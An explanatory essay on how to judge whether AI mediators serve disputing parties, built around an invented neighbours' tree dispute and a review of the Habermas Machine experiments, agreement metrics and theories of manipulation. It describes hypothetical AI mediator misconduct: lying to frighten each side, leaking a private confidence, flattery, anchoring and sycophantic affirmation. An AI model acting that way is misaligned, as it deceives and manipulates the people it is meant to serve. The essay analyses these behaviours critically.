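# Agreement or manipulation: how to judge whether an AI mediator has served the people in dispute

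## AI mediators and whose intent they serve

An AI mediator is a computer system that helps people who disagree find something they can all accept. It may summarise what they have written, ask them questions, draft a text or propose terms, but it has no power to decide for them. Most run on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers have tried them on political questions and private quarrels, and usually judge the result by how far people moved toward agreement. It is less clear whether this movement shows that the mediator served those people, because people can agree for bad reasons as well as good ones.

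### A dispute over a tree

Colin and Ruth are invented neighbours. Colin has a twelve-metre sycamore beside the fence, which his late wife planted. It shades Ruth's vegetable beds for most of the afternoon, and she believes its roots cracked her garden path. She wants six metres off the top and £800 toward a new path. Colin blames a leaking drain for the cracks, wants to keep the tree as it is and offers nothing. They no longer speak. Their housing association gives them both access to an AI mediator on their phones.

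Ruth and Colin each type an account of the problem. The mediator asks Ruth whether the shade or the path bothers her more, and asks Colin what he fears would happen to the tree. It summarises both positions, lets each of them correct the summary, and then drafts terms: two metres off the top of the tree, £300 toward the path, and no more complaints to the association. After a round of comments, both press "accept".

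Real systems tend to do only part of this job. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements of common ground on political questions but leaves others to run live conversations. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested a mediator that sends messages, including suggested trade-offs, while two people argue. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) built a system that talks privately with one party to prepare them for a negotiation. *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (Cho, Zachry and McDonald, 2025) lists other kinds, including legal platforms that predict how a case would end and suggest a resolution, and group-chat agents that prompt quieter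 members to speak.

None of these is an arbitrator. An arbitrator hears both sides and rules, so if Ruth and Colin had gone to one, a ruling of two metres would bind Colin. In mediation he can walk away and keep his tree. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), an ethical code shared by the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, defines mediation as a process in which an impartial third party helps people communicate and negotiate and "promotes voluntary decision making". A mediator needs the parties' consent before taking on another role in the same dispute.

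Ruth and Colin reached a settlement, an agreement to act on certain terms, when they pressed "accept". They need not believe the same things, so Ruth may still think that the roots broke her path, and Colin may still think that he has paid £300 for someone else's drain. If both had come to think that the drain was at fault, they would have a shared belief, which can exist without a settlement. The distinction matters when comparing studies. In the tree dispute, the terms may be all that anyone cares about. A group that discusses whether to lower the voting age has no terms to carry out, so researchers look for convergence, a narrowing of the gap between people's positions from before the discussion to after it.

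A mediator also has to choose whether to talk to the parties together or separately, in private meetings called caucuses. In *The Initial Mediation Session*, Wissler and Hinshaw cite reports that the traditional joint opening session is in decline and that in some mediations the parties never meet. An AI mediator can also keep the parties apart by design. Ruth and Colin, for example, typed only to the mediator.

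Ruth can tell the mediator in private that she hopes to sell her house in spring and mostly wants the quarrel over by then, which she would be foolish to tell Colin. Under the Model Standards, a mediator may not pass on such a confidence, "directly or indirectly", without her consent. An AI mediator that sees both sets of messages while it drafts can break that rule without quoting her, for example by proposing a low payment because she is in a hurry.

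There is some evidence on the effects of caucusing with human mediators. The Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016) reports on 116 court cases, with 269 participants, that researchers observed in Maryland. The larger the share of a session that people spent in caucus, the more likely they were to report that the mediator had controlled the outcome, pressured them and kept issues from coming out. Their cases were also more likely to return to court within a year for enforcement. Yet caucus time had no statistically significant effect on whether they reached an agreement, so counting only agreements would have missed these differences. The caucuses were not randomly assigned, and mediators may separate the angriest people, although the researchers generally adjusted for hostility and case complexity. A separate Maryland Judiciary study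 of family cases had more mixed results. More caucus time was associated with better ratings of the mediator's respect and even-handedness, but also with more hopelessness about the dispute.

### Serving one person and serving two

A chatbot with a single user has a fairly clear job, which is to find out what that person wants and help them get it. With Ruth and Colin at the other end, helping one can hurt the other. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, trace the difficulty to training: the example conversations contain one user role, and the later training on human preferences usually reduces everyone's judgements to one score. They write the task of serving several people as a choice of the action *a* that maximises

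$$\sum_{i} w_i \, U_i(a)$$

within whatever rules apply on authority and privacy. Here $U_i(a)$ is how well the action serves person *i*, and $w_i$ is how much that person counts. The weights have to come from outside. In an office the hierarchy can supply them, and Yang and colleagues tested models on cases of that sort, such as a chief executive who orders a halt to a project while an engineer asks to carry on. Conflict between users cut the accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5 from 86% to 62%, but that of GLM-5.3, the best model overall, only from 94% to 91%. Stronger models, then, are getting good at following a ranking. Ruth and Colin have no ranking, and a more capable model does not give anyone the authority to invent one.

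The mediator also cannot simply look for what everybody wants. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that the overlap between people's preferences shrinks rapidly as their number grows. Even two neighbours may share little beyond a wish to end the dispute.

Developers have mostly trained assistants to help whoever is talking to them. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) treats that habit as a hazard for systems that act for one person against another, because they end up helping the opponent too. In a mediator, the same habit can do a different kind of harm by entrenching each side, and Bergen and Kraus seem to have observed this. Their system prepared 20 students for a simulated dispute between roommates, and professional human mediators prepared 18 others. The AI's messages contained affirming content at a rate of 36.6%,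 against 18.9% for the humans. Afterwards, the students who had talked to the AI rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before (up 0.20 on a five-point scale), while those who had talked to a human rated them as less important (down 0.36). Bergen and Kraus take this as a sign of entrenchment in the first group and flexibility in the second. The evidence is weak, with only 38 students and chats of about ten minutes, and revised instructions later brought the AI's affirmation rate down to 16.8%. But in the tree dispute, a mediator that warmly agreed with Ruth at noon and with Colin at one o'clock could please them both while widening the gap between them.

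What, then, do the parties want? Their intent has three layers, and it helps to keep them apart.

- **A good result for oneself.** Ruth wants light and money, Colin wants his tree, and here their interests mostly collide.
- **An end to the dispute.** They may share this wish, though nobody should assume it. Colin could be quite content with a stalemate, since the tree stands for as long as it lasts.
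- **A fair process.** Both have an interest in an accurate summary, an equal hearing, honest information and the freedom to refuse, even if they are at odds on everything else.

The rate at which people press "accept" mainly reflects their wish to be finished. Bergen and Kraus draw their measures from the Subjective Value Inventory, a standard questionnaire that asks how people feel about the terms, their own competence, the fairness of the process and their relationship with the other side. In political deliberation, *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that critics repeatedly complain that endorsement alone is an inadequate measure, and that participants must be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents what they said.

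Lawyers who mediate avoid the problem of divided service by not claiming to look after either party's interests. Under the American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 518* (2025), a lawyer-mediator represents neither party and should not tell a party that a settlement is in that party's best interest, but may provide truthful information that helps the party decide. Its reasoning is that people expect an opponent to exaggerate and discount for it, but have no similar reason to be on guard with a neutral mediator. So a mediator who tells Ruth that £300 is the most Colin will pay, knowing this is false, commits misconduct, whereas Colin's own lawyer would have some room to bluff. The opinion binds lawyers, not software, but its argument applies to any mediator that people believe is neutral.

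### The freedom not to agree

The first of the Model Standards concerns party self-determination, which it defines as "a voluntary, uncoerced decision in which each party makes free and informed choices". Parties can make choices about the process as well as the outcome, and they can choose to leave. A mediator must not undermine this freedom "for reasons such as higher settlement rates, egos, increased fees", or because of pressure from court staff, programme administrators and others. The Standards list mutually satisfactory agreements last among the purposes of mediation, with the qualification "when desired".

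So the profession foresaw that a mediator concerned with the settlement rate might pressure people to settle, and it ruled that out. It also advises against any fee that depends on the result or the size of the settlement. A developer who trains a mediator to maximise acceptances gives the model a similar incentive. The Model Standards lack the force of law unless a court or regulator adopts them, and they acknowledge that a mediator cannot personally guarantee that each choice is free and informed. This makes the principle hard to test, because one has to infer whether Colin accepted freely, even though his answer is on record.

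### Why agreement became the yardstick

Agreement is easy to measure. The housing association can count button presses the same afternoon without surveying anybody, whereas it takes a year or more to find out whether the neighbours are still civil and whether Colin paid. The association also wants the file closed, so it hopes to see the number of agreements rise.

Researchers used settlement rates to assess court mediation long before AI mediators existed. *The Effectiveness of Court Connected Dispute Resolution in Civil Cases* surveyed the research and found that virtually all studies of mediation had examined the settlement rate, which was between 47% and 78% in most of them. In *But Is It Good*, Welsh (2021) reviewed the public reports of US state courts and concluded that many states see their courts' main role as receiving and disposing of cases. Welsh also found that no state regularly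 reports the effects of the different processes that lead to disposition, and only thirteen publish any information on their total numbers of settlements or voluntary dismissals.

People who build and test AI mediators also measure success by agreement. *SoCRATES* (2026), a benchmark, compares models by "consensus gain", and the best model averaged 34.4. *ProMediate* (2025) scores both the mediator's skill and the consensus reached in simulated negotiations. To track consensus, it has a language model infer the parties' attitudes "from utterance text only", so an unspoken objection cannot lower the consensus score.

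Agreement gives some indication of how people experienced a mediation. In the Maryland district courts, people who reached an agreement were more likely to report that both sides had listened, that the outcome was fair and that they were satisfied with it. In follow-up calls some months later, however, having reached an agreement made no significant difference to any of the long-term outcomes that the Administrative Office of the Courts measured.

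### Four explanations of the same agreement

Suppose the app had asked Ruth and Colin, before and after the mediation, how many metres should come off the tree. Before it, Ruth answered six and Colin none. Afterwards both answered two, and both accepted the terms. At least four explanations fit these facts.

Ruth and Colin may have changed their minds because they learned something. The mediator suggested a tree surgeon, whose report they both read. Ruth found out that the top two metres cast most of the shade on her beds, and Colin learned that a light cut wouldn't harm the sycamore. Either of them could explain the change to a friend and give good reasons for it.

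The mediator could instead have manipulated Colin and Ruth by lying to them. It could have written to Colin that Ruth had a solicitor ready to sue, and to Ruth that the association nearly always sides with the owner of a tree, frightening each of them into compromising. Lies like these are clearly manipulative, but accounts of manipulation differ over harder cases.

A mediator can anchor a negotiation without lying. The mediator's first draft happened to suggest two metres, perhaps because a similar case had ended there, and the neighbours haggled around that figure. If the draft had suggested four, they would have settled somewhere near four and felt just as satisfied. Both may still be able to live with an anchored settlement, but the number in it depends more on the draft than on them.

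In the last story, Ruth typed "two" but still wants six. The mediator's summary had described her as open to compromise. She corrected it, but the phrase came back in the next version and she let it stand. By the end she was tired, she supposed the association would read her answers, and she didn't want to look like the difficult one.

The stories can also mix, with Colin learning something while Ruth gives up. Researchers cannot tell which is true from one pair of neighbours, so they study many pairs and rely on a few basic tools. A before-and-after survey asks the same people the same questions before and after the mediation, to find out whose views changed and by how much. A control group of comparable people answers those questions without the mediation, which shows how much would have changed anyway. Random assignment uses chance to determine who gets the mediation, so that the groups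 do not differ systematically in anything else.

Hale and Gratch, for example, compared disputes that had an AI mediator with disputes that had a human one or none. Courts can rarely arrange such a clean comparison. For the Maryland Judiciary's *Impact of ADR on responsibility, empowerment, and resolution* (ADR is alternative dispute resolution, a family of processes that includes mediation), researchers surveyed people who used an ADR programme, then suspended it and surveyed people in similar cases who were not offered it. This control group was not randomly assigned, so they had to check the two groups for differences and adjust for those they found. The design did let them separate the effect of the process from the effect of reaching an agreement. People who reached an agreement through the programme were more satisfied with the judicial system than others, while people who settled on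 their own were not.

Even a well-randomised trial could not show which of the four stories is true of Ruth and Colin. It could establish that mediation brings neighbours to agree, but the mediator's conduct led to the agreement in all four stories. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change something more specific, such as the number in the first draft, or check what the mediator told each side, or ask Ruth again some months later, when she is sure that nobody from the association will read her answer.

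## Does agreement show success? The Habermas Machine experiments

To call an agreement a success is to make an argument, though people rarely spell it out. It has four premises:

1. The parties' positions moved closer together.
2. The mediator caused that movement.
3. The movement came from a better understanding of the issue or of each other.
4. Movement of that kind is what the parties wanted.

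If all four are true, the mediator served the parties. But any of them can be false and the agreement can still look the same from outside. If the app frightened Colin with an invented solicitor, it caused him to change his position, but he now understands the dispute less well. If Ruth typed "two" but still wants six, her position hasn't changed.

The Habermas Machine is a good case for testing these premises because its developers measured a great deal and put their data online. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with 5,734 adults in the UK. The machine is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, according to the paper, proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree.

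### How the machine works

The participants, usually in groups of five, never talk to each other. They take a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and spend about fifteen minutes on it:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, 65 words long on average, usually with reasons.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts sixteen candidate group statements.
3. A second, smaller model reads one person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the sixteen drafts. It does the same for everyone else in the group.
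4. The machine holds a simulated election. It combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates in pairs, and picks a winner. Under this rule, several near-identical drafts do not split the vote.
5. The machine repeats the process to produce several winners and shows them to the group. People rate and rank them, and a real election under the same rule selects one.
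6. Each person privately writes a critique of that statement.
7. The machine drafts revised statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. The group ranks these too, and then everyone chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

The predicting model learned from real rankings. The researchers broke each ranking into pairs and fitted what statisticians call a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every statement *s* a score $r_i(s)$ for person *i*, so that

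$$P(i \text{ prefers } s \text{ to } t) = \frac{e^{r_i(s)}}{e^{r_i(s)} + e^{r_i(t)}}$$

Two statements with equal scores should each win half the time, and a statement with a one-point lead should win about 73% of the time. The drafting model learned from earlier statements that participants had rated highly. The cut-off was an average above five on a seven-point scale, according to *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the paper's supplementary materials.

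So the whole system aims to produce statements that group members will say they agree with. In their later essay, Tessler and colleagues credit most of its success to the predictions and the simulated election, which pick the most acceptable draft. The training did not reward the machine for changing anyone's position. Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 model, so the experiments are better evidence about the design than about how persuasive a current model would be in the same role.

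The machine did well on its own target. In 75 groups of six, the researchers picked one member at random to act as mediator, gave that person some training and promised a bonus for each statement that the group preferred. The other five saw one statement from the human and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words against 105) and length affected the ratings, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 raters also found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no reliable difference in whether the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result is only weak evidence of how the machine would do against professionals.

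Participants also preferred the statement revised after their critiques to the original in 64% to 68% of cases, depending on the cohort. People may like a text better after working on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which 245 participants wrote critiques and then ranked revisions, some generated with the critiques and some without. They ranked the revisions generated with the critiques higher, which shows that the machine does respond to people's objections.

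### Did positions move closer?

Before the first question and after the last one, participants rated their positions on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (7), with 4 as neutral. The researchers turned each group's ratings into an index of agreement:

$$G = 100 \times \frac{|A - D|}{n}$$

Here *A* is the number of people who agree to any extent, *D* the number who disagree to any extent, and *n* the size of the group. A group of five scores 20 if it splits three to two, 60 if it splits four to one, and 100 if everyone is on the same side. A neutral person counts for neither side, so four in favour and one neutral gives 80.

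The index depends only on which side of neutral people are on. If one person in a group split three to two goes from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree", the index rises from 20 to 60. If a group's ratings instead move from 7, 7, 7, 1 and 1 to 5, 5, 5, 3 and 3, everyone has gone from a strong view to a mild one, and the gap between the two camps has shrunk by two thirds. The index stays at 20, because the group is still split three to two.

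Other measures behave differently. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, studied 1,173 Americans who discussed a policy in groups of three, some of them after thinking it over with a chatbot. For convergence, they took the change in the distance between a group's two most extreme opinions. Three invented groups of five show how far the two measures can part company:

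| Ratings before | Ratings after | Agreement index | Distance between extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 1, 1 | 5, 5, 5, 3, 3 | 20 → 20 | 6 → 2 |
| 5, 5, 5, 3, 3 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 3 | 20 → 60 | 2 → 2 |
| 5, 5, 5, 4, 3 | 7, 7, 7, 5, 1 | 40 → 60 | 2 → 6 |

In the last row, everyone has become more extreme or taken a side, and the lone dissenter is further from the rest than ever, yet the agreement index has gone up.

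In the three main cohorts, which had 1,692 participants in 349 groups, the index rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points. In a group of five, each person who crosses from the smaller side to the larger raises the index by 40 points. An average rise of 8 points would therefore result if one person crossed in one discussion out of five, or one person in 25, and the sides stayed the same in the other four discussions. This is a net figure, since people crossed in both directions, and the rise would also fit a larger number of people moving only as far as neutral.

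In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose by almost 16 points, from 22.8% to 38.6%, while the index rose by 8.6 points. The two results are compatible, because a group split four to one becomes unanimous when one person changes sides. If all the newly unanimous groups had started with that split, those changes would account for 6.3 of the 8.6 points. The published averages don't show whether they did. About three groups in five were still not unanimous afterwards.

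Participants' own reports also point to a modest effect. They said their view had moved closer to the group's opinion after 30.1% of rounds, had not changed after 60.3%, and had moved in some other way after 4.6%. On average, then, reported positions did move toward the same side. How much closer people came to each other is uncertain, and the index could overstate or understate it.

### Did the mediator cause it?

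People might converge just because they read what others think. To check this, Tessler and colleagues recruited another 372 participants in 75 groups, who wrote opinions on the same kind of question but then rated each other's opinions instead of group statements. Their agreement index fell by half a point, well within the margin of error, and the difference from the mediated groups was statistically significant. The comparison also weakens other explanations, such as that people answer a question differently the second time, or that an hour's thought is enough to bring them together.

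The researchers recruited this cohort separately, which makes the comparison weaker than if they had randomly assigned people from one pool. Its members also wrote no critiques, so they did less work on each question than people in the main cohorts, and the extra effort might have affected the results.

The groups with a human mediator are a useful comparison because they also had no critique phase. In the rounds where the human's statement beat the machine's, positions converged in a similar way. The researchers had not committed to this exploratory analysis in advance. They suggest that the convergence may come from the mediation process rather than from the AI itself. *habermas machine* also reports that human mediators and the machine raised group agreement by about the same amount.

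Reading and judging a text written on behalf of the whole group seems to be what shifts people's positions. This is good evidence that mediation caused the shift, though a misleading text could have produced the same result.

### Did people come to understand more?

The more strongly a participant endorsed the final statement, the more their later position reflected what the others in the group had thought at the start. Tessler and colleagues take this as a sign that a good statement of common ground allowed people to shift. That is plausible, but easy-going people would also tend to endorse the statement and move toward the group's views, even if they had learned nothing from it.

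The surveys give more direct evidence. In their later essay, Tessler and colleagues report that participants often said they had learned about the issue and about other people's views. Participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a viewpoint, and most of the time they felt that they had influenced the outcome. This counts against the idea that people were pressured into agreeing. But the answers are people's impressions at the end of a session, and a person who has picked up a falsehood also feels that they have learned something. The machine cannot check facts, and its developers acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement.

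Participants also said, after 66.6% of rounds, that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. They reported no change of view after 60.3% of rounds, so in at least 27% of rounds they must have reported both that their view was the same as before and that the machine had put it better than they had. The machine may have helped them say what they meant, which is a real service even without a change of mind. Or it may have written something broad enough for them to recognise their own view in it.

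Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, doubts that understanding contributed much to the agreement. Participants write and vote alone, so they never defend a view to each other or answer an objection. Palomo Hernández argues that their views shift because the machine imposes a possible agreement, based on its prediction of what they will find acceptable. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, call the result "deliberation without citizens".

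"Imposing" is too strong a word for a process in which most people reported no change and anyone could keep their view. People can also learn from an argument without meeting the person who made it. Participants usually gave reasons for their opinions, and a group statement, or a revision that answers a critique, can pass those reasons on to others. But Palomo Hernández is right about the selection. The machine picks the draft that people are likely to rank highly, and they may do so because it makes a good case or because it is soothing. To separate the two, researchers could show some groups a statement with its reasons and others a statement that takes the same position without them. If both moved people equally, the reasons did not cause the shift.

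Another approach is to judge the quality of a discussion instead of its result. Li and colleagues accept that a change of belief may come from reflection or from steering by the AI, so they do not count it as good in itself. Their main measure was the Discourse Quality Index, which scores, among other things, whether people justify their claims and how they treat counterarguments. Groups whose members had first reflected with the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups who had watched an unrelated video. The Habermas Machine offers no conversation to score, which makes it harder to find out how its participants treated each other's reasons.

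If people learned something, at least part of the change should last. Participants rated their positions only immediately before and after each session, and the article reports no later follow-up. The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with three weekly sessions, where they could easily have asked people again about the previous week's questions, but the article doesn't report that they did. Their later essay treats the long-term acceptance of such proposals as an open question.

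### Did the machine favour a side?

If a mediator leans toward one answer and the group follows, people may have changed their views because of the lean and not because they understood more. To look for this, the researchers measured each text's position on a question using a program that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. For each question, they drew a line from a plain "no" ("we should not raise taxes") to a plain "yes" and scored other texts by where they fell along it. The scores for people's written opinions matched their own ratings fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64.

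This let them estimate how much weight the machine gave to each side. On average, the minority made up 29% of its group, and the first statements gave minority opinions a proportionate weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. So when people in the minority object, the text moves toward their views and gives them more weight than their share of the group.

Positions nevertheless drifted toward the majority. The larger side grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the smaller side in 20% to 26%. This might be because the majority had the better arguments more often, or because people kept reading statements that favoured it.

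The first test for slant addressed the second possibility. For each group, the researchers calculated the fraction of statements it read that fell on the majority's side of the group's median opinion. They then checked whether groups with a higher fraction moved further toward the majority. The estimated effect, 0.058 with a standard error of 0.07, was indistinguishable from zero.

The other test used the citizens' assembly, where 200 people, chosen to be representative of the UK population, discussed the same nine questions in separate groups. On five of the nine, opinion tended to shift in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39% to 51%, and for encouraging national pride from 42% to 57%. Opinion moved less strongly toward a higher minimum wage and reaching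 net zero, and did not move on Brexit. Four of the five shifts were toward positions usually associated with the left, which could reflect political bias in the model. To test for this, the researchers checked whether groups that read more statements on the "agree" side of their median opinion also had more members who moved toward agreeing. The estimate was 0.11, again with a standard error of 0.07.

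The tests do not support a conclusion as firm as the one in the article's summary, that the shifts were "not attributable to biases in the AI". An estimate of 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07 gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.25. If both quantities are simple proportions, as the descriptions suggest, the top of that range would mean that going from no statements on the "agree" side to all of them on it moves an extra quarter of the group, which is more than one person in a group of five. The data are compatible with no effect, but also with one that is large compared with the average movement in these experiments.

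The tests would miss some kinds of slant. They compare groups with each other, so if the machine gave every group's statement on prisons the same sympathetic framing, all the groups might move together and the comparisons would not reveal why. The scores also measure only where a text stands between yes and no, and a statement exactly in the middle can still influence readers through the reasons it puts first. Even as a measure of position, the scores are imprecise, accounting for about 41% of the variation in people's ratings. An imprecise measure of slant tends to make the estimated effect of slant look smaller than it is. None of this shows that the Habermas Machine was biased, but a later study did find a mediator steering groups.

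### Did the parties want agreement?

The participants did not bring a dispute with them. Most were paid recruits from an online research platform, and nothing depended on what they decided. The researchers wrote 175 sample questions, had a language model produce 10,000 similar ones, and removed those that might provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández objects that people who deliberate democratically should control their own agenda, though he grants that the machine could just as easily run on questions they choose. A more basic problem for judging whether the machine served the participants is that nobody recorded what they hoped to get out of the discussion, so there is nothing to compare the results with.

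The developers decided what counted as a good result. In *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, Wichers objects that they built the system to move people toward agreement and then treated convergence as evidence that deliberation had worked. If so, the experiments could show that the machine produces agreement, but not that the agreement is worth having.

This objection applies fully to endorsement. The machine chose its statements by predicting which ones people would rank highly, so their endorsement shows that the predictions worked. The results on positions are less circular, because the training did not reward any change in them. People could easily have liked the statements without changing their positions. Even so, the reduction in division was not necessarily a benefit, and it was the developers who presented it as an improvement.

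Wichers also writes that the machine requires a single statement with collective endorsement and treats anything else as failure. Palomo Hernández similarly claims that the design rules out ending without agreement. Both claims overstate what the mechanism requires. The election always produces a winner, even if nobody likes it much, and most groups in the first cohort were not unanimous at the end. The claims are fairer as a criticism of how the developers reported their results, because the developers offered no measure on which an honest and well-understood disagreement would have scored well.

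Some critics base their arguments on Habermas's own work. In Palomo Hernández's reading, people who deliberate must be open to agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to get their way. They do not have to reach agreement, though, and whatever they decide stays open to challenge. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but warns that a "generator of consensus" raises problems about the nature of the agreement and about moral inclusivity. According to the summary in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in communicating with each other. The Habermas Machine let people write critiques contesting how it represented them, and these changed the text, but there was only one round of critiques and the machine decided how to respond.

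Wichers also quotes the philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra, who fears that people will see the machine's statements as "inherently more neutral or fair" and examine them less critically. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, accepts that the findings are statistically sound but argues that maximising agreement reduces deliberation to optimising language.

The developers foresaw part of this criticism and replied that a group statement need not express a single view. They argue that people may endorse a statement without agreeing with all of it, because they regard it as the outcome of a fair process and a form of "settled disagreement". Their later essay develops this idea by defining common ground as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. A statement could list what the group agrees and disagrees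 on, which would give the group an agenda for its next meeting.

A text like that could serve people very well. Colin and Ruth would be better off with an accurate note that they disagree about the roots than with a vague sentence about "shared concerns". But the reply is a weak defence of the experiments for two reasons. First, participants were asked "do you personally agree with this statement?", which is a strange way to find out whether they consider it a fair record of a disagreement. Second, if many of them did answer in that spirit, high endorsement no longer shows that they agreed, so anyone who uses this reply to deny that the machine forces consensus can't also cite endorsement as evidence of consensus. Asking separately whether participants personally agreed with the statement and whether it represented everyone fairly would have distinguished the two.

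Endorsement can also rise because a statement says less. In their later essay, the developers warn that optimising for endorsement in much larger groups might lead to short, bland statements. They found the statements in their small groups informative, but the incentive to say less exists in groups of any size, because somebody might reject any specific claim.

### Agreement that exists already and agreement that the mediator makes

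In *Position*, a paper in favour of using AI to support democratic deliberation, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) suggest another way to judge such systems. They distinguish AI that discovers consensus among positions people have already stated from AI that generates consensus statements itself. In their view, the first supports human deliberation, while the second risks replacing it. They worry especially about systems that manufacture consensus through persuasion, because people might then agree without having learned what makes an agreement valuable.

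Pol.is, an online platform, is closer to discovery. Participants submit short statements and vote on each other's, and the software looks for statements that win support from groups who otherwise disagree. If people on both sides voted for the same statement, nobody had to persuade them of it, and they have learned something true about each other. In the tree dispute, Ruth and Colin might each have written, without knowing the other had, that they would accept a surveyor's word on what cracked the path. A mediator that pointed this out would have discovered an agreement. The two-metre figure was different because neither of them had proposed it.

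By this standard the Habermas Machine mostly generates, since it writes every group statement itself. But an agreement is not necessarily new because the machine wrote the words. The machine may put into one sentence what five people had already said in five ways, which would explain why so many felt that it had expressed their unchanged view better than they had. At other times it adds an idea. *habermas machine* reproduces a session from the supplementary materials in which five people discussed compulsory voting. The winning statement proposed that the government invest in ways of raising turnout without coercion, which none of the five had mentioned. By the end, four of them opposed fining people who do not vote. The fifth, who had not taken part in the critique round, still disagreed.

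One could test for this directly. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes a "knockout" check, in which the system removes a participant's contribution and rewrites the passage. If the passage disappears, it depended on that person. A sentence that survives the removal of each contribution in turn may express something several people said, or something the machine would have written anyway. To tell which, one would also have to remove several contributions at once. One could also show the finished statement to new people who hold the same opinions as the original group but have not been through the process. If they endorse it straight away, the mediation probably found agreement that already existed. If they resist it, something in the mediation produced the agreement.

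The distinction does not neatly separate good mediation from bad. A system that only discovers still has to choose what to show. Wichers points out that Polis is designed to make the more divisive views less prominent. People in a dispute also often need a proposal that none of them has thought of, which is one reason to bring in a mediator. Spending money on turnout could be exactly what a group wants once somebody suggests it. But its members cannot have wanted it beforehand, so their earlier opinions are no evidence that it serves them. That evidence has to come from how they judge the proposal and whether the mediator left them free to judge it.

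## When persuasion by a mediator becomes manipulation

Colin can refuse any terms the mediator proposes, but a mediator can leave him that freedom and still interfere with how he uses it. Inventing a solicitor to frighten him would be an obvious example. Much of what mediators do to bring people closer is less obvious, and the same move can look like skill to one observer and manipulation to another. Suppose the app in the tree dispute did these five things:

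1. Ruth types that Colin is a selfish old man who has stolen her sunlight. The mediator tells Colin that Ruth is upset about losing the light on her vegetables.
2. The mediator tells Ruth in private, truthfully, that she has no surveyor's report and that a leaking drain can crack a path. It leaves out that Colin has no evidence of a leak.
3. It tells both neighbours that most people accept terms like these.
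4. It tells Colin that he has been far more generous than most people would be, and that someone so big-hearted could surely spare two metres.
5. It suggests that Colin lend Ruth the sunny strip at the bottom of his garden for her vegetables, and that she stop asking him to cut the tree. Neither of them had thought of this.

Many people would object to the flattery, but few to the last of these. Explaining why is harder, because philosophers disagree about what manipulation is.

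### Four accounts and their gaps

Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three families. These accounts usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative.

One family of accounts holds that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as well as people imagine. Taken literally, the idea leaves out guilt trips, because the target is still thinking. If it includes every non-rational influence, it covers too much, such as graphic smoking warnings and dressing up for an interview. One could reply that emotions are part of reasoning, but then one has to say which appeals to emotion are manipulative, which is close to the original question. Massimo Renzo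 instead holds that a manipulator exploits the target's own reasoning so that they respond badly to the reasons they have. This fits more cases, but accounts like it still have to settle which kind of reason matters (moral, prudential and so on).

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as "hidden influence", which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they add that the manipulator targets and exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. This definition fits deception and the use of biases that people don't notice in themselves. It also explains why manipulation seems to threaten autonomy, because people cannot scrutinise an influence they cannot see. But it doesn't fit nagging and peer pressure well, because both are easy to notice. Some philosophers reply that the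 manipulator's intention is hidden in these cases, but a teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide the intention.

On the trickery account, a manipulator gets the target to adopt something faulty, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation or a fixation on something irrelevant. Iago does all of this to Othello. The account has trouble with charm and emotional blackmail, which can work without any trick. Its defenders also disagree about whether the manipulator must regard the belief as faulty or whether it only has to be faulty in fact. This matters a good deal for language models, which can pass on a falsehood without anything like knowing that it is false.

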